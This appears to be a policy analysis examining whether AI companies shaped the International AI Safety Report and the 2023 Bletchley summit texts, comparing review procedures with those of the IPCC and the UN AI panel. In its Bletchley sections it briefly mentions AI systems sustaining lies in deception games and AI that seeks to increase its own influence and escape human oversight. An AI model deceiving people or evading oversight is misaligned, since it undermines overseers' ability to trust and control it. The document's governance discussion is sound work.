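| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, jobs or access to computers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts, or sharing only favourable ones | 9 |
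| Status | Gaining deference through technical or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing news coverage, for instance by paying for content | 7 |

Several interviewees described conduct that fits the critics' charges. The British expert said that companies hosted workshops for policymakers to "frame the question" of which AI harms are important. An executive at a US think tank said that companies' voluntary policies had in effect set the agenda for regulation. An AI ethics researcher complained that the focus on text and image generation left military, police and surveillance uses ignored. That is also a kind of distraction, but it shifts attention from some present uses of AI to others, rather than to a future catastrophe.

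A former congressional staffer recalled a hearing at which experts from a cryptocurrency exchange gave "genuinely helpful information", mixed with points that served their employer. AI companies could also mix the two in their advice.

Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues count a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and company influence brought it about. Frequent meetings with officials don't meet that standard, and neither does persuading them of something true. When interviewees imagined capture, most feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors.

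The sample was small and not random, and showing people a list of channels may have prompted them to mention more of them. The table counts the interviews in which a channel was treated as important, not how often it changed a policy. Wei and colleagues also left out influence that might benefit the public, so their study doesn't show whether companies did more good than harm. The study covers US policy, and its findings may not apply to a summit declaration.

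Birhane and colleagues studied the summits more directly, through press coverage. They drew up a list of 27 industry tactics, searched for them in 100 news articles, and counted 249 instances. Many of the articles were published around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The most common arguments in companies' favour were that regulation stifles innovation and that it amounts to red tape.

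The team identified 11 recurring arguments. Warnings about extreme future risk were not among them, and praise for self-regulation was one of the less common ones. In the articles studied, companies and their allies mostly argued openly against rules, and there was little sign of the strategy that Kayser-Bril describes.

The method has weaknesses. A quarter of the articles came from a collection the researchers' own circle had put together, and the rest came from Reuters, which reports what people say in public. Two people read each article, and before they discussed their answers, they had chosen exactly the same tactics for only 21 of the 100 articles and had no tactic in common for 35. The list of tactics includes both exaggerating what AI can do and minimising its harms, so a high total cannot show which way companies pushed. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't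 establish any effect on regulation.

### Replies to the critics

Many people who stress extreme risk do not work for AI companies. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Report, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, are university professors. Both signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Perrigo reported that many in the industry dismissed the pause as unenforceable. Protesters outside the Bletchley summit demanded a halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, and Suleyman told the press that he disagreed with such calls. The people most worried about catastrophe were demanding limits that companies did not want, which suggests that the worry does not come only from the industry.

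Kayser-Bril has a partial answer, since Elon Musk and some other executives also signed the March letter, and none of them stopped work. The figures on research funding are also relevant, because an academic without a company post may still have taken company money. But funding hardly explains why a professor would ask for a pause that the funders rejected.

Discussing dangers early can also be sound policy, even when it suits a company. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* compares AI with the internet, whose designers did not expect deliberate misuse and held no discussion like the one at Bletchley. Users now face cyber attacks as a result.

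The agenda did not stay as narrow as critics had feared in October. Kak told Perrigo that the summit's scope seemed to have widened late in the process to include nearer-term risks, which she welcomed. She took from the Bletchley Declaration that states needed to deal with near-term harm and that it was connected to long-term harm. Either companies did not control the agenda or they did not insist on keeping present harms off it. The public criticism may also have worked.

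Companies did not all want the same description of risk. Releasing a model's weights can't be undone, so it looks reckless if the model might help someone cause a catastrophe. Companies that publish their models therefore have a commercial reason to resist talk of extreme risk, while companies with closed models may gain from it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed a letter in favour of openness that the Mozilla Foundation published on 31 October 2023. Amanda Brock of the industry body OpenUK also pressed for open-source developers to have more of a say. According to ITPro's *The UK’s hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, her case for open innovation does not seem to have prevailed at the summit. That result may have pleased developers of closed models, but it wasn't a victory for the whole industry.

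Companies and investors also make accusations of regulatory capture. The forum post *Reverse regulatory capture* describes business interests that warn of captured regulators in order to prevent any regulation. Wei and colleagues doubted the sincerity of some such accusations, and their examples included statements by LeCun and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central government regulator for AI. It finds that large technology companies have more often exploited existing rules than asked for new barriers, contrary to the usual claim that large firms want strict rules to keep small rivals out.

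## The case that the Report's procedures kept company influence small

Most complaints about company influence concern the summits, where officials and company staff talked in private. By contrast, independent writers draft the Report, and its chair decides what goes in. Someone who trusts these procedures can accept that companies had motives to bias the Report's account of risk and still conclude that they had little opportunity to do so.

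The UK government made the strongest version of this claim on its web page for the 2025 edition: "There was no industry or government influence over the content." It then described a review with "valuable input from global civil society and industry leaders", and said the chair and writers had considered all the feedback and included it "where needed". The government has since withdrawn the page, saying that the Report had moved to its own website.

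Both statements can be true if "influence" means the power to decide, since companies sent comments and other people chose what to do with them, but not if it means any effect on the text. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, thanked the industry and civil society reviewers for feedback that made the edition "more comprehensive than it otherwise would have been". Their comments must therefore have changed the text, though he did not say which group prompted which changes.

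The edition itself makes only the narrower claim that the experts writing it "collectively had full discretion over its content". This would be true even if they had freely accepted every company suggestion. By contrast, the 2026 foreword to the second full edition, by the UK's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, called that edition the result of "strong collaboration" with "industry partners", among others.

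### How a draft becomes the published text

Bengio and colleagues describe the path that the 2026 edition took:

1. More than 30 people, led by Bengio, two lead writers and three chapter leads, wrote the text.
2. Outside specialists read early drafts.
3. The Expert Advisory Panel, 24 senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society reviewed a consolidated draft.
4. The writers, leads and chair considered the comments and included them where they thought it appropriate.

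Company representatives therefore came in late, when the consolidated draft already had chapters, an order and main claims, and specialists had checked parts of it. A reviewer could still object to a chapter's emphasis, but would have had to persuade the writers to redo finished work. The timing matters because framing depends heavily on early choices about what to cover.

The Report's writers did not work for the companies they were writing about. Bengio and colleagues list the writing team's affiliations, which are mostly universities, think tanks and non-profits and include no AI developers. The same is true of the 2025 edition.

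Company reviewers also had to compete with many other readers. The senior advisers in 2026 included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned of extreme risks, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. Vidushi Marda, who had called decisions at Bletchley opaque, was a senior adviser for both full editions. If a writer softened a warning to please a company, some of these people would probably notice, provided they saw the change.

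The writers' right to decide gives less protection against comments that are correct but one-sided. Suppose a draft contains ten sentences that overstate a risk and ten that understate it, and company reviewers point out only the overstatements. The writers, who are free to reject any comment, check each one, find that the reviewers are right and correct all ten. Each change makes the draft more accurate, but the ten remaining errors all understate the risk. Civil society reviewers could restore the balance by pointing out the understatements, but not if the relevant facts are in unpublished company test results.

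### The written rules

The UK government published the Report's principles and procedures on 1 February 2024, before the first edition came out. The document, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), uses the Report's earlier name.

Paragraph 17 gives the chair, Yoshua Bengio, "final decision-making authority" over the Report's scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, including the final wording. The panel advises him but cannot overrule him. A company that wants a sentence changed has to convince Bengio or his writers, and it has no formal way to block publication if they refuse.

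Under paragraph 33, panel members see a near-final version, and those who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. Companies lack this right, so they cannot use the threat of a published dissent to win a change. But this also means that readers cannot see what a company disputed, which makes company influence harder to measure.

Under paragraph 7, reports should be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". Paragraph 3 calls for a process that is "open and publicly known", except where governments need confidentiality. The rules do not specify how contributors should declare their interests, who should check the declarations or what should happen if someone has a conflict.

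They also do not mention review by industry. They give roles to the chair, the writers, the senior advisers, the panel and the secretariat, but they do not cover which companies to invite, how long reviewers should have or whether writers must answer reviewers' comments. The public knows about the companies' part in the review only from the brief descriptions in the editions.

The government expected to revise the rules. Paragraph 14 calls for an update before further reports, and paragraph 15 limits everything below it to the first two publications, the interim edition and the first full edition. The rules are on the UK government's page *International AI Safety Report* (2024), whose update log records only one later change, to the list of panel members in July 2025. If the team agreed new procedures for the 2026 edition, the government did not add them to that page.

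Formally, neither the chair's final say nor the panel's right to record dissent applied to the 2026 edition. The principle on interests comes before paragraph 15, so the limit does not affect it. The practice seems to have continued anyway, since Bengio and colleagues say that the chair had "ultimate responsibility" and that the writing team had full discretion.

The secretariat was more directly involved in the drafting than any company. It advises the chair on which writers to appoint, collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow. Staff from AISI and Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, share this work. The rules leave decisions to the chair, but they include no safeguard designed for a secretariat that needs the companies' goodwill.

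### The industry reviewers of 2025 and 2026

Both full editions name the organisations that reviewed them. The industry list has 14 entries in 2025, counting Deloitte's American and British firms as one, and 18 in 2026.

| Edition reviewed | Industry reviewers |
|---|---|
| Both | Advai, Anthropic, Cohere, Deloitte, G42, Google DeepMind, Harmony Intelligence, Hugging Face, IBM, Meta, Microsoft |
| 2025 only | Lelapa AI, Shutterstock, Zhipu |
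| 2026 only | Digital Umuganda, Domyn, HumAIn, LG AI Research, Naver, OpenAI, Qhala |

The biggest change in the 2026 list is the addition of OpenAI. Zhipu, a Chinese developer that signed the Seoul commitments, is no longer listed, which leaves no major Chinese developer on the list. Amazon, Mistral AI and xAI signed in Seoul but are on neither the 2025 nor the 2026 list. DeepSeek is also on neither list, although Bengio discussed its R1 model in a note at the front of the 2025 edition.

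Bengio and colleagues do not explain these absences. A company might not have been invited, might have declined, or might have missed a deadline. The lists also do not show how much each company wrote, which chapters it commented on, or whether the comments came from engineers or policy staff. An engineer might correct the description of a test, while a policy adviser might be more interested in how the Report describes regulation.

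Some reviewers have different interests from large developers. Shutterstock, for example, sells images. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) lists Harmony Intelligence among Australia's contributors, alongside non-profits such as Good Ancestors Policy. Civil society had 19 entries in 2025 and 30 in 2026, more than industry in both years. One of the 30 is NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, so the boundary between the two lists is not exact.

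Civil society's larger numbers don't necessarily give it more influence. A developer can know things about its own model that 30 outside organisations don't, so the writers might reasonably trust its comments on that model more. The totals are still evidence that companies weren't the only outside reviewers.

A company can also affect the Report without reviewing it. After the writing period for the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3. The results prompted Bengio to add his note on what they might mean for the pace of AI progress and its risks. OpenAI was not on that year's list of reviewers, and the rules on review do not cover this kind of influence.

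### Company staff in other roles

The 2026 edition also thanks 71 "informal reviewers" by name, without giving their affiliations. Some appear to be company staff. Allan Dafoe has held a senior post at Google DeepMind, and James Manyika has held one at its parent company, Google. If they still held those posts when they read the drafts, Google's involvement in the review went beyond what the industry list shows. Others have left the industry, including Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI. Many more are academics.

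The informal reviewers may be the outside specialists who read the early drafts, but Bengio and colleagues do not say so. If they are, some company staff saw the text while it was still changing, which would weaken the argument that industry became involved late. The missing affiliations also fit poorly with paragraph 7. A reader who doesn't recognise a name cannot tell from the edition who employs that person, and listing employers would have added only a few lines.

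Governments nominated several people with company posts to the Expert Advisory Panel. Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, Mexico chose José Ramón López Portillo of LobsterTel, and the Philippines chose Dominic Vincent Ligot of CirroLytix. The panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), dated July of that year, still includes Kitano, as chief technology officer, and López Portillo, as managing director. The Philippines was then due to make a new nomination.

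None of these companies is among the leading developers of general-purpose AI. For the 2025 edition, however, the three nominees could have had a dissenting view printed, an option that reviewers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not have.

The United States nominated an official from its Department of Commerce for the 2025 edition, but it is not among the countries listed for 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 countries with a nominee, one fewer than the year before. American developers could still comment as companies, but their government no longer had a nominee through whom they might reach the panel.

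The 2025 edition notes that Pascale Fung was a senior adviser before taking a role at Meta, and that Olubayo Adekanmbi was one before joining EqualyzAI. This lets readers take Fung's move into account. These notes don't cover consulting fees, shares or research grants.

### What the climate panel publishes

The 2024 rules can be judged against the practices of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The UK government's press release on the rules, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, describes them as "inspired by best practice in similar initiatives such as those of the IPCC".

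The IPCC publishes much more about its reviews than the Report does. Any interested expert can register as a reviewer, and experts comment on two successive drafts. The authors must write a reply to each comment on those drafts, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024). Experts and governments sent 206,478 comments on the Sixth Assessment Report, the latest full set of reports. Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), the drafts, comments and replies go online after the final report is complete.

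The IPCC told reviewers of its Sixth Assessment Report that their comments would not be anonymous, and it lists their names and affiliations in an annex to the final reports, according to a guide by the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies. Anyone who suspects an oil company of weakening a chapter can look up what its staff asked for, read the authors' reply and compare the draft with the published version.

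The IPCC also appoints review editors, normally two to four for each chapter. They make sure authors properly consider every substantive comment, and they may not write or review the material they oversee. The Report's published rules include no such role, and its writers judge comments on their own text.

Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 edition of the Report lists an appendix of drafts, comments or replies in its contents. Outsiders can compare one edition with the next, but they cannot see whether a sentence changed after a company read it. This makes it hard to test either the third view, that procedures kept company influence small, or its opposite.

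The need for speed is the best excuse for a lighter review process. The IPCC normally gives experts eight weeks to review a draft. The 2025 edition of the Report came out less than eight weeks after writing ended, and by then OpenAI's results had made parts of it dated. Two long rounds of review would have made the problem worse. But the IPCC publishes review comments after a report is finished, so the Report's team could do the same without delaying an edition.

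A better argument for secrecy is that company staff may be more candid in private. A developer might tell the writers that a planned sentence is wrong, based on a test it has not published, but say nothing if its comment would appear online. The team could address this concern by publishing the comments without confidential details.

### Declarations of interest and authors from oil companies

The IPCC's rules on conflicts of interest are less open than its rules on comments. The IPCC (2024) policy requires its leaders, lead authors, review editors and professional support staff to disclose relevant interests. The disclosure form covers employment and consulting, research funding, investments, patents and other ties that might seem to affect their judgement. The IPCC keeps the completed forms confidential and destroys them five years after the end of the assessment cycle.

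The IPCC's policy distinguishes a conflict of interest, where someone could gain directly and materially from what a report contains, from bias, where someone only holds a strong opinion. The IPCC tries to offset bias by choosing authors with different views. In exceptional cases, an author with a conflict may stay if their contribution is unique and the IPCC can manage the conflict, but a committee must then disclose it publicly and give its reasons.

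Under the IPCC's rules, expert reviewers do not have to fill in the form, so a reviewer from Anthropic would not have to declare any interests, but the public could read the reviewer's comments. The Report's 2024 principle on interests is broader, since it covers everyone "contributing to outputs". In practice, the two editions list the writers' affiliations and the reviewing organisations. The writers may have made private declarations, as IPCC authors do, but neither edition mentions any in its account of the process.

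The Report has been stricter than the IPCC about who writes it. According to Truthout, an employee of Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, was one of two coordinating lead authors of a chapter in the last IPCC assessment, and a longtime Chevron employee was review editor of the chapter on energy systems. "Obviously, none of this was secret," said Julia Steinberger, a lead author of another part of the same assessment. Earlier, 108 civil society groups objected to authors from ExxonMobil and Saudi Aramco on an IPCC special report about 1.5°C of warming, according to the Council of Canadians' *108 civil society groups raise industry conflict of interest alarms*.

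The dispute returned in 2025, when the Saudi government put forward Mustafa Babiker, an economist who had worked for Aramco for almost two decades, and critics denounced the proposal as "political capture" (Mathiesen 2025, *Saudis, US drive strife inside global climate science body*). Two months later the IPCC made Babiker a coordinating lead author of its next report (Mathiesen 2025, *Saudi Aramco employee named lead author of global climate report*). An equivalent appointment to the Report would put an employee of OpenAI or Google DeepMind in charge of a chapter.

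Governments also have more power at the IPCC, where they approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A government that shares its oil industry's interests can therefore fight over single words. The Report's chair needs no such approval, so companies have one less way to influence the text through friendly governments.

### The UN's panel on AI

The newer UN panel on AI, which Bengio also co-chairs, includes company staff as full members. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists 40 members, including Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft and Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce. All serve in a personal capacity.

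The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that the panel's members "exercised full discretion" over what to include, wording very close to the Report's. Those members included employees of Google DeepMind and Meta, while staff of the same two companies could only comment on the Report. Readers can therefore infer little about company influence from the phrase "full discretion" unless they also know who the authors are.

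The UN's AI panel has firmer rules on conflicts of interest. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest at nomination, and members to keep their disclosures up to date. No more than two members may be affiliated with the same company or other organization. Companies may help fund the panel, but all voluntary contributions must be public. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the secretariat cannot approve or change the panel's findings.

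Critics still found the arrangements too weak. When the General Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complained that the panel had published no individual declarations. The panel had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but had not disclosed the amounts or any conditions. They stressed that these omissions were "not evidence of capture".

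Tucker and colleagues pointed to stricter practices at the European Medicines Agency, which has a searchable database of its experts' declarations of interests, and the World Health Organization, which discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. They wanted the UN panel to publish its members' declarations and its responses to expert feedback, and to set rules for when members must step aside. The panel could make these changes before its first comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027.

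| | The Report | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff as authors | None from a developer in the 2025 or 2026 writing team | Yes, including Saudi Aramco staff | Yes, including Google DeepMind and Meta staff |
| Who settles the text | Chair and writers | Authors; governments approve the summary line by line | Panel members, by broad consensus |
| Declarations of interest | A general principle; none in either edition | Required of leaders, lead authors and review editors; kept confidential | Required of all members; not published individually |
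| Comments and replies | None in either edition | Published after the final report | None in the preliminary report |

Researchers had proposed keeping companies further from the UN panel's central work. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed that the main expert committee exclude anyone whom a company employed or paid substantial consulting fees. Former employees could join, and each specialist working group could include up to three experts with industry ties. Large developers and smaller firms would sit on a separate advisory council, which would meet the committee at least three times a year and comment on its working draft. Morse and colleagues argued that industry professionals have "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks" and might share more of it if they met the committee regularly.

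This arrangement resembles the Report's, with independent authors and companies as commenters, but it would leave more of a public record. The industry council could add footnotes to the final text if all its members agreed. Readers of the Report would then learn what the companies jointly disputed, but not about comments they disagreed on, such as a request from Meta about open models that a developer of closed models opposed.

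## What company staff contributed to the Bletchley papers and agreements

The Report's procedures date from February 2024, so they did not cover the earlier Bletchley summit. British officials decided separately for each document how to involve companies. They asked some company staff to comment on background papers, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and invited executives to join political leaders for a session on testing. Readers can use the resulting texts to make a first check on whether companies corrected the official account of risk or biased it.

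### The discussion paper

The UK government released *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, on 26 October 2023. Its acknowledgements name eight expert reviewers but not their employers. Three worked for AI companies at the time. Sara Hooker led a research lab at Cohere, William Isaac was a scientist at Google DeepMind, and Irene Solaiman worked on policy at Hugging Face. Four came from universities or public research: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, John McDermid of the University of York, and Alexander Babuta of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The eighth, Paul Christiano, had left OpenAI and ran a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. According to the acknowledgements, the reviewers "only provided comments for consideration". The published paper does not include those comments.

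Much of the finished text would have been uncomfortable for a developer to read. Officials wrote that AI companies may have too little economic reason to invest in safety, and compared the problem to climate change, where polluters bear only part of the harm their emissions cause. They warned that competition could lead to a "race to the bottom" on safety, and that a few firms with great market power could reduce innovation and leave people with less control over their personal data.

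Officials also covered present harms. The paper lists societal harms, such as biased decisions in hiring, lending and healthcare, before its other two groups of risks, misuse and loss of control. However, it leaves out most narrower AI systems.

On loss of control, officials wrote that an AI system could reduce human control by its own actions only if it had both the disposition to do so and the ability to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition could come from someone's instructions or from unintended goals. Officials found early signs of relevant abilities, such as maintaining a coherent lie in simple deception games, but judged them too weak to pose significant risks at the time. They reported, without seeming to favor either view, that many experts thought the danger very unlikely and that many others feared a permanent catastrophe.

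One passage in the introduction suits the companies. Officials described the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust in AI and of its trustworthiness, because this could permanently deny people its benefits. Officials therefore ranked public distrust of the companies' products above cyberattacks and biological weapons as a danger. But the British government was already promoting AI as a source of growth, so they needed no prompting from a company to write this.

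### The annex on future risks

The UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, prepared *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* between April and September 2023. Its acknowledgements name 50 people, 15 of whom worked for companies. Seven were at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Microsoft had two, and Anthropic, Cohere, Conjecture, IBM, OpenAI and Stability AI had one each. Nobody on the list worked for Meta or Amazon.

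At least four of the 15 worked in policy or public affairs, three also held university posts, and one, Connor Leahy of Conjecture, was a critic of the large developers. Six of the other people named had posts at the Alan Turing Institute, almost as many as Google DeepMind's seven. The Office thanked everyone together for giving advice, joining workshops or commenting on drafts, so a person on the list may have commented on a draft or only attended a workshop.

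The Office took advice from 15 people at companies, and some company views appeared in its paper. It asked its experts when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, might arrive. Answers ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never, and several people at leading labs thought that some form of it was possible within five to ten years. Close to these estimates, the Office warned that many of the experts who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it, and that companies needed their models to look powerful to attract investors. It judged these incentives "highly likely to influence the public and private statements from industry figures". The annex includes a scale on which "highly likely" means 80–90%.

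The paper also warned that if a few closed models came to dominate, unequal access and market concentration would create risks, which might be worse if the models' makers had "disproportionate influence over their regulation".

The Office found too little evidence to rule out existential risk, which the annex defines as human extinction or the collapse of society. It added that many experts thought this very unlikely and saw few plausible ways for it to happen. The Office also said it was "inefficient" to concentrate on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones, since work on today's problems would help with later ones. Campaigners made much the same argument in their open letter to Sunak.

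The annex's executive summary uses a different phrase for the experts' view of existential risk, "highly unlikely", which means a 10–20% chance on the annex's own scale. The main text suggests that the Office meant something much lower. If so, the phrase misstates the most disputed number in the paper, and the error remained after whatever checking the 50 contributors did.

The annex's five scenarios for 2030 tend to be pessimistic. The Office left out any that were "largely benign or favourable" because it wanted to help officials test policies against difficult futures. In one, authorities struggle to control open-source AI agents, a scenario that suits makers of closed models. In another, a big company launches something like AGI and governments have to deal with the power of private firms. More than 30 experts from industry and academia contributed to the scenarios, but the Office does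 not say who suggested what. Its list of possible remedies includes requiring companies to report large training runs and carry out safety assessments.

### The companies' safety policies

In September 2023, Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan asked leading developers for their safety policies, according to the UK government's 27 October press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The release names six companies that had replied: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The page that links to the policies also includes one from a seventh company, the start-up Inflection.

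On that page the UK government says it requested policies across nine areas. LBC's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (2023) also describes the nine as proposed by the government. Officials chose the list, but they took most of the headings from promises that companies had already made. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the UK government paper that accompanied the policies, explains that six headings matched voluntary commitments that leading developers made to the White House in July 2023.

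| Where the heading came from | Headings |
|---|---|
| Companies' promises of July 2023 | Testing models, including by attacking them; sharing information; security, including for model weights; channels for reporting vulnerabilities; labels for AI-generated material; research on AI's risks |
| Suggestions by the UK government | Preventing and monitoring misuse; controlling and auditing training data |
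| Listed separately by the UK government | Responsible capability scaling |

Companies could answer most of these questions from work they had already promised to do. OpenAI (2023) presented its summit paper as an update on its July commitments.

The origin of "responsible capability scaling" is less clear. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September. A week later ARC Evals, a testing group at Christiano's non-profit, published its own account of the idea, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which is now on the site of its successor, METR. Such a policy aims to keep a developer's protective measures ahead of its models' dangerous capabilities. In the British government's version, a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to safeguards for each one, and prepares to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready.

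Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's reply under this heading, begins by calling it heartening that the government had advocated the idea. Anthropic wanted all leading developers to adopt such policies. Its chief executive explained the company's own policy at the summit. *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* describe it as a response to the speed of AI progress, driven by computing power that was growing eightfold a year. The heading suited Microsoft (2023) less well. The company answered partly by referring readers to OpenAI, which was developing its new models on Microsoft's computers.

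The dates and the similar names make it likely that officials took the idea from Anthropic, from ARC Evals or from people who knew both. But officials did not simply copy Anthropic's policy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compared the policy with the government's guidance and found that it fell short of several practices the guidance described. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* recommends above all that Anthropic and other companies define risk thresholds that outsiders can verify. The government had asked for thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. It also wanted companies to consult outsiders about where to set the thresholds and to tell the authorities when a model reached one. Anthropic's policy did not yet define its fourth safety level.

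Officials were much less firm about whether companies had to do any of this. They called their paper a "potential menu", mandated no combination of practices, and wrote that companies were "best placed to determine their applicability". This fits the complaint that voluntary company measures became the normal answer to AI risk. The choice of headings also had limits. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2023) in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, pointed to key priorities that no company policy addresses.

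Companies later described their part in the Bletchley summit more formally. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) refers to voluntary commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul, although companies signed a text only in Seoul. At Bletchley they answered a minister's request and took part in a session on testing.

### The Bletchley Declaration

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the Declaration as an agreement among the attending countries. Fortune (2023) called it a compromise between "frenemies and outright rivals", including the United States. Officials negotiated it, and no source describes company staff taking part in the talks.

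Companies may still have read the text early. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, described a draft of 16 October that the organisers had circulated to "attendees". They do not say whether it went only to governments or also to the business executives among the roughly 100 people expected at the summit. Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October.

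The passages they quoted differ from the final text, which the UK government published on 1 November.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| How people build and use AI | It "must be" safe and responsible | It "should be" |
| Source of possible catastrophic harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Weight given to misuse and loss of control | "The most significant of these risks" | "Substantial risks" |
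| What loss of control means | AI systems may "seek to increase their own influence" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |

All these changes made the text milder. The last change is the largest, because the draft described an AI system that pursues power and the final version describes a technical problem. If companies were responsible for the edits, they were playing down risks, not using extreme risks as a distraction.

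States had their own reasons to soften the draft, since they wanted different things and vaguer wording is easier for many governments to accept. The EU was keen for the text to cover loss of control, according to Milligan and Deutsch, so any pressure to weaken that passage probably came from elsewhere.

The discussion paper, published ten days after the draft, contains almost the same words about AI systems that seek influence and reduce human control, with a note that experts dispute the idea. The words were still in that paper after three company employees had commented on it, but they disappeared from the text that dozens of governments had to approve. Bargaining between states is therefore the more likely explanation for their removal, although a company could have lobbied a government without leaving a trace in either document.

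### The roundtables

On the summit's first day, company staff joined ministers, academics and civil society groups in eight roundtable discussions. Four of the chairs were ministers or officials, two were academics and two led non-profits, so none came from a company. Large technology companies had, however, founded one of the non-profits, the Partnership on AI. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) gives the main points of each discussion, agreed with its chair, and does not attribute remarks to anyone.

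Some of the summaries are less alarming. The roundtable on loss of control, led by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, found current systems "relatively easily controlled". They needed human prompting, generally failed when asked to plan towards a goal, and could do little in the physical world. The group agreed that current models posed no existential risk and was unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that could substantially escape human oversight. The roundtable on misuse found that GPT-4 and similar models made attacks only "slightly easier" for unskilled people, but still called the risks to the public significant.

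A company that sells AI models would have liked the first of these findings much more than the next part of the same summary, in which the group raised the possibility of greater restrictions on frontier AI development, or even a pause in some aspects of it.

Other groups openly criticized industry practice. The roundtable on responsible scaling, which Donelan chaired, welcomed the companies' policies but called them "just the baseline". Participants wanted better policies within months and did not accept company policies as a substitute for regulation. The scientific community's roundtable, led by the UK's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, wanted sellers of AI to be responsible for proving it safe. It also called for off switches that nobody can remove and warned about concentrated power. Participants in a discussion chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford used "existential threat"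 to refer to what known AI risks could do to democracy, human rights and equality.

Teo's group concluded that there was insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI "if misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". The annex's executive summary has almost exactly the same sentence, so whoever wrote up the session probably had the annex to hand. Wording from a paper to which 15 company employees had contributed thus probably entered the summary of a discussion among ministers, without any company having to ask for it at that stage. The sentence neither asserts an existential threat nor rules one out, and nobody has shown that a company wrote it.

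### The safety-testing statement

Only one agreement from the summit names companies as parties. *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement the UK government issued after a session on 2 November, lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Ten countries and the EU also took part, but China did not. A chair's statement carries no signatures, so the document is the British government's own account of what the participants had accepted.

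By that account, the companies acknowledged that developers are responsible for devising and running safety tests and for finding technical ways to reduce risks. They also acknowledged that governments have a growing role in ensuring that outsiders test models before and after release. The tests should look for dangers to national security and public safety and significant societal harms. A UK government press release described this as a move away from leaving safety judgements solely to the companies.

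Nearly all the concrete plans in the statement are for governments to carry out. They would invest in testing, share results with countries where a model was due for release, explore staff exchanges and work towards common standards. No company promised in the text to hand over a model, announce a release in advance or hold back a model that failed a test. The statement does not even mention the early access that Sunak announced that day. Officials may have thought it too obvious to include, since nobody can test an unreleased model without access to it.

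The statement also omits the Declaration's phrase about developers' "particularly strong responsibility". Made a day later, with the companies present, it calls safety "a shared responsibility" and adds that businesses and people who use AI have duties too. A company's lawyers would prefer this wording. However, the Declaration had already mentioned safety across the whole life cycle of an AI system, so the idea was not new, and no published draft shows when or why the emphasis changed.

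Another clause makes the country where a company develops its models responsible for arranging outside tests, under local law. Eight of the ten companies were American, so this responsibility fell mainly to the US government. That could suit companies worried about demands from many governments at once, but the US government could equally have made it a condition.

The Blavatnik School of Government found that both the Declaration and the testing agreement gave relatively little detail. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing frontier models that same month, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

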